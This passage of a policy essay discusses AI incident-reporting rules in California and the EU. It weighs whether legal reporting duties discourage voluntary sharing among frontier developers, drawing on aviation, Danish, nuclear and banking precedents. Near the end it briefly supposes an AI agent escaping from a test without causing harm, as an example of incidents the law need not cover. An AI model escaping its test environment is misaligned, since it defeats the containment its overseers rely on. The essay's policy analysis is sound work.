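A report filed on time may still not reach other developers. California's emergency office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. For everyone else, it must publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in January 2027. Suppose developer A has a critical safety incident on 1 February 2026 and reports it on the last permitted day, 16 February. Developer B might first read about it eleven months after it happened, in a summary that omits who was involved and perhaps the technical details B would need.

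The EU's AI Office will probably learn more, and sooner, but those lessons won't necessarily reach rival developers either. Governments have good reasons for this secrecy, since a detailed report could help attackers or expose trade secrets. Still, NASA publishes tens of thousands of aviation reports without naming the pilots. Hiding a company's identity would be harder because there are so few frontier developers.

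A 2022 American law requires companies in essential industries to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, and directs the government to warn others without identifying the victim. It generally bars regulators from using a report to punish the company that sent it. Officials were still finishing the detailed rules in February 2026.

Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal from the Future Society, a nonprofit, for a national database where companies could report AI incidents and alert the government to new threats. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), is also meant to improve how the government tracks AI incidents. A database would help rival developers only if they could search it.

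### Does a duty to report make companies say less?

The Frontier Model Forum fears that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. The opposite view is that a legal duty sets the same minimum for every developer, so a company that is open about accidents no longer stands out as careless.

In the earlier illustration, the threshold for sharing incidents was 0.83, but it could rise or fall. If the fear of penalties raises the sender's loss from 3 to 5, the threshold rises to 0.96. If the developer has to tell officials anyway and expects the story to come out, the loss from telling rivals might be only 1 and the chance of detection might rise from 0.2 to 0.8, which would lower the threshold to 0.20. Which effect is larger depends on what happens to a company after it reports.

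Aviation provides the best evidence for the Forum's side, because pilots distrusted the FAA's own reporting scheme until NASA took it over. The researchers who fought the Conficker worm withheld details from police for similar reasons. In both cases, though, people feared what the recipient could do with the information, and neither case involved a legal duty to report.

Denmark's experience suggests that a legal duty to report doesn't have to discourage reporting. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and pilots, while promising to keep reports confidential and not to punish honest mistakes that were reported promptly. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Because Denmark introduced the duty and the protections together, these figures can't separate their effects, but the protections probably caused most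 of the increase.

Those were individuals reporting to an authority, whereas the Forum involves companies sharing information with each other. Nuclear power is a closer test. Operators must notify the NRC of certain events within hours and send a written account within 60 days, and the NRC publishes most of these accounts. INPO has used them to write its own warnings to plants. Here compulsory reports plainly contributed to voluntary sharing, although the operators faced little competition. Since May 2022, American banks have also had to tell their regulators about serious computer incidents within 36 hours, and FS-ISAC is still running. Nobody seems to have measured whether its members share less than they used to.

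There is very little evidence on whether legal duties to report reduce voluntary sharing between AI companies. California's law had been in force for more than four months when the Forum published its brief. The brief described the first year of sharing as promising and gave no example of a member that had stopped sharing because of the law. Without figures from the Forum, however, outsiders could not tell whether sharing had declined. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI notified the EU and still published a long technical report. But OpenAI was under heavy public pressure by then, so the case shows little about whether companies would share information about accidents that nobody else has noticed.

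Whether the Forum's fear is justified also depends on details of the law. California's rules require a developer to report an incident whether or not it tells anyone else, and they do not require it to report a rival's accident that it hears about. Telling a rival could still be risky when it is unclear whether an incident must be reported. Company A might decide that an event falls below the reporting threshold and describe it frankly to Company B, and a prosecutor might later read the message. A law could remove most of that risk by preventing officials from using such messages against the sender.

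The Forum makes a stronger argument about deadlines, warning that a report due too soon will be unreliable if officials expect a full explanation. OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after discovering its link to the Hugging Face break-in, so a 72-hour report would have contained little about the cause. The EU's sequence of first, interim and final reports deals with this sensibly. The final report might also make voluntary sharing easier, because a company can send rivals an edited version with little extra work.

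The case for a common minimum is weaker because the minimum is so low. A developer could comply with California's law and never mention an agent that escaped from a test and did no harm. Its lawyers might even decide that staff should say nothing about incidents below the legal threshold. Adding near misses, as GovAI proposes, would raise the minimum but also produce many more reports. The California agency that receives them is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, whereas NASA's analysts can sort through thousands of near misses because they have specialised in it for fifty years.
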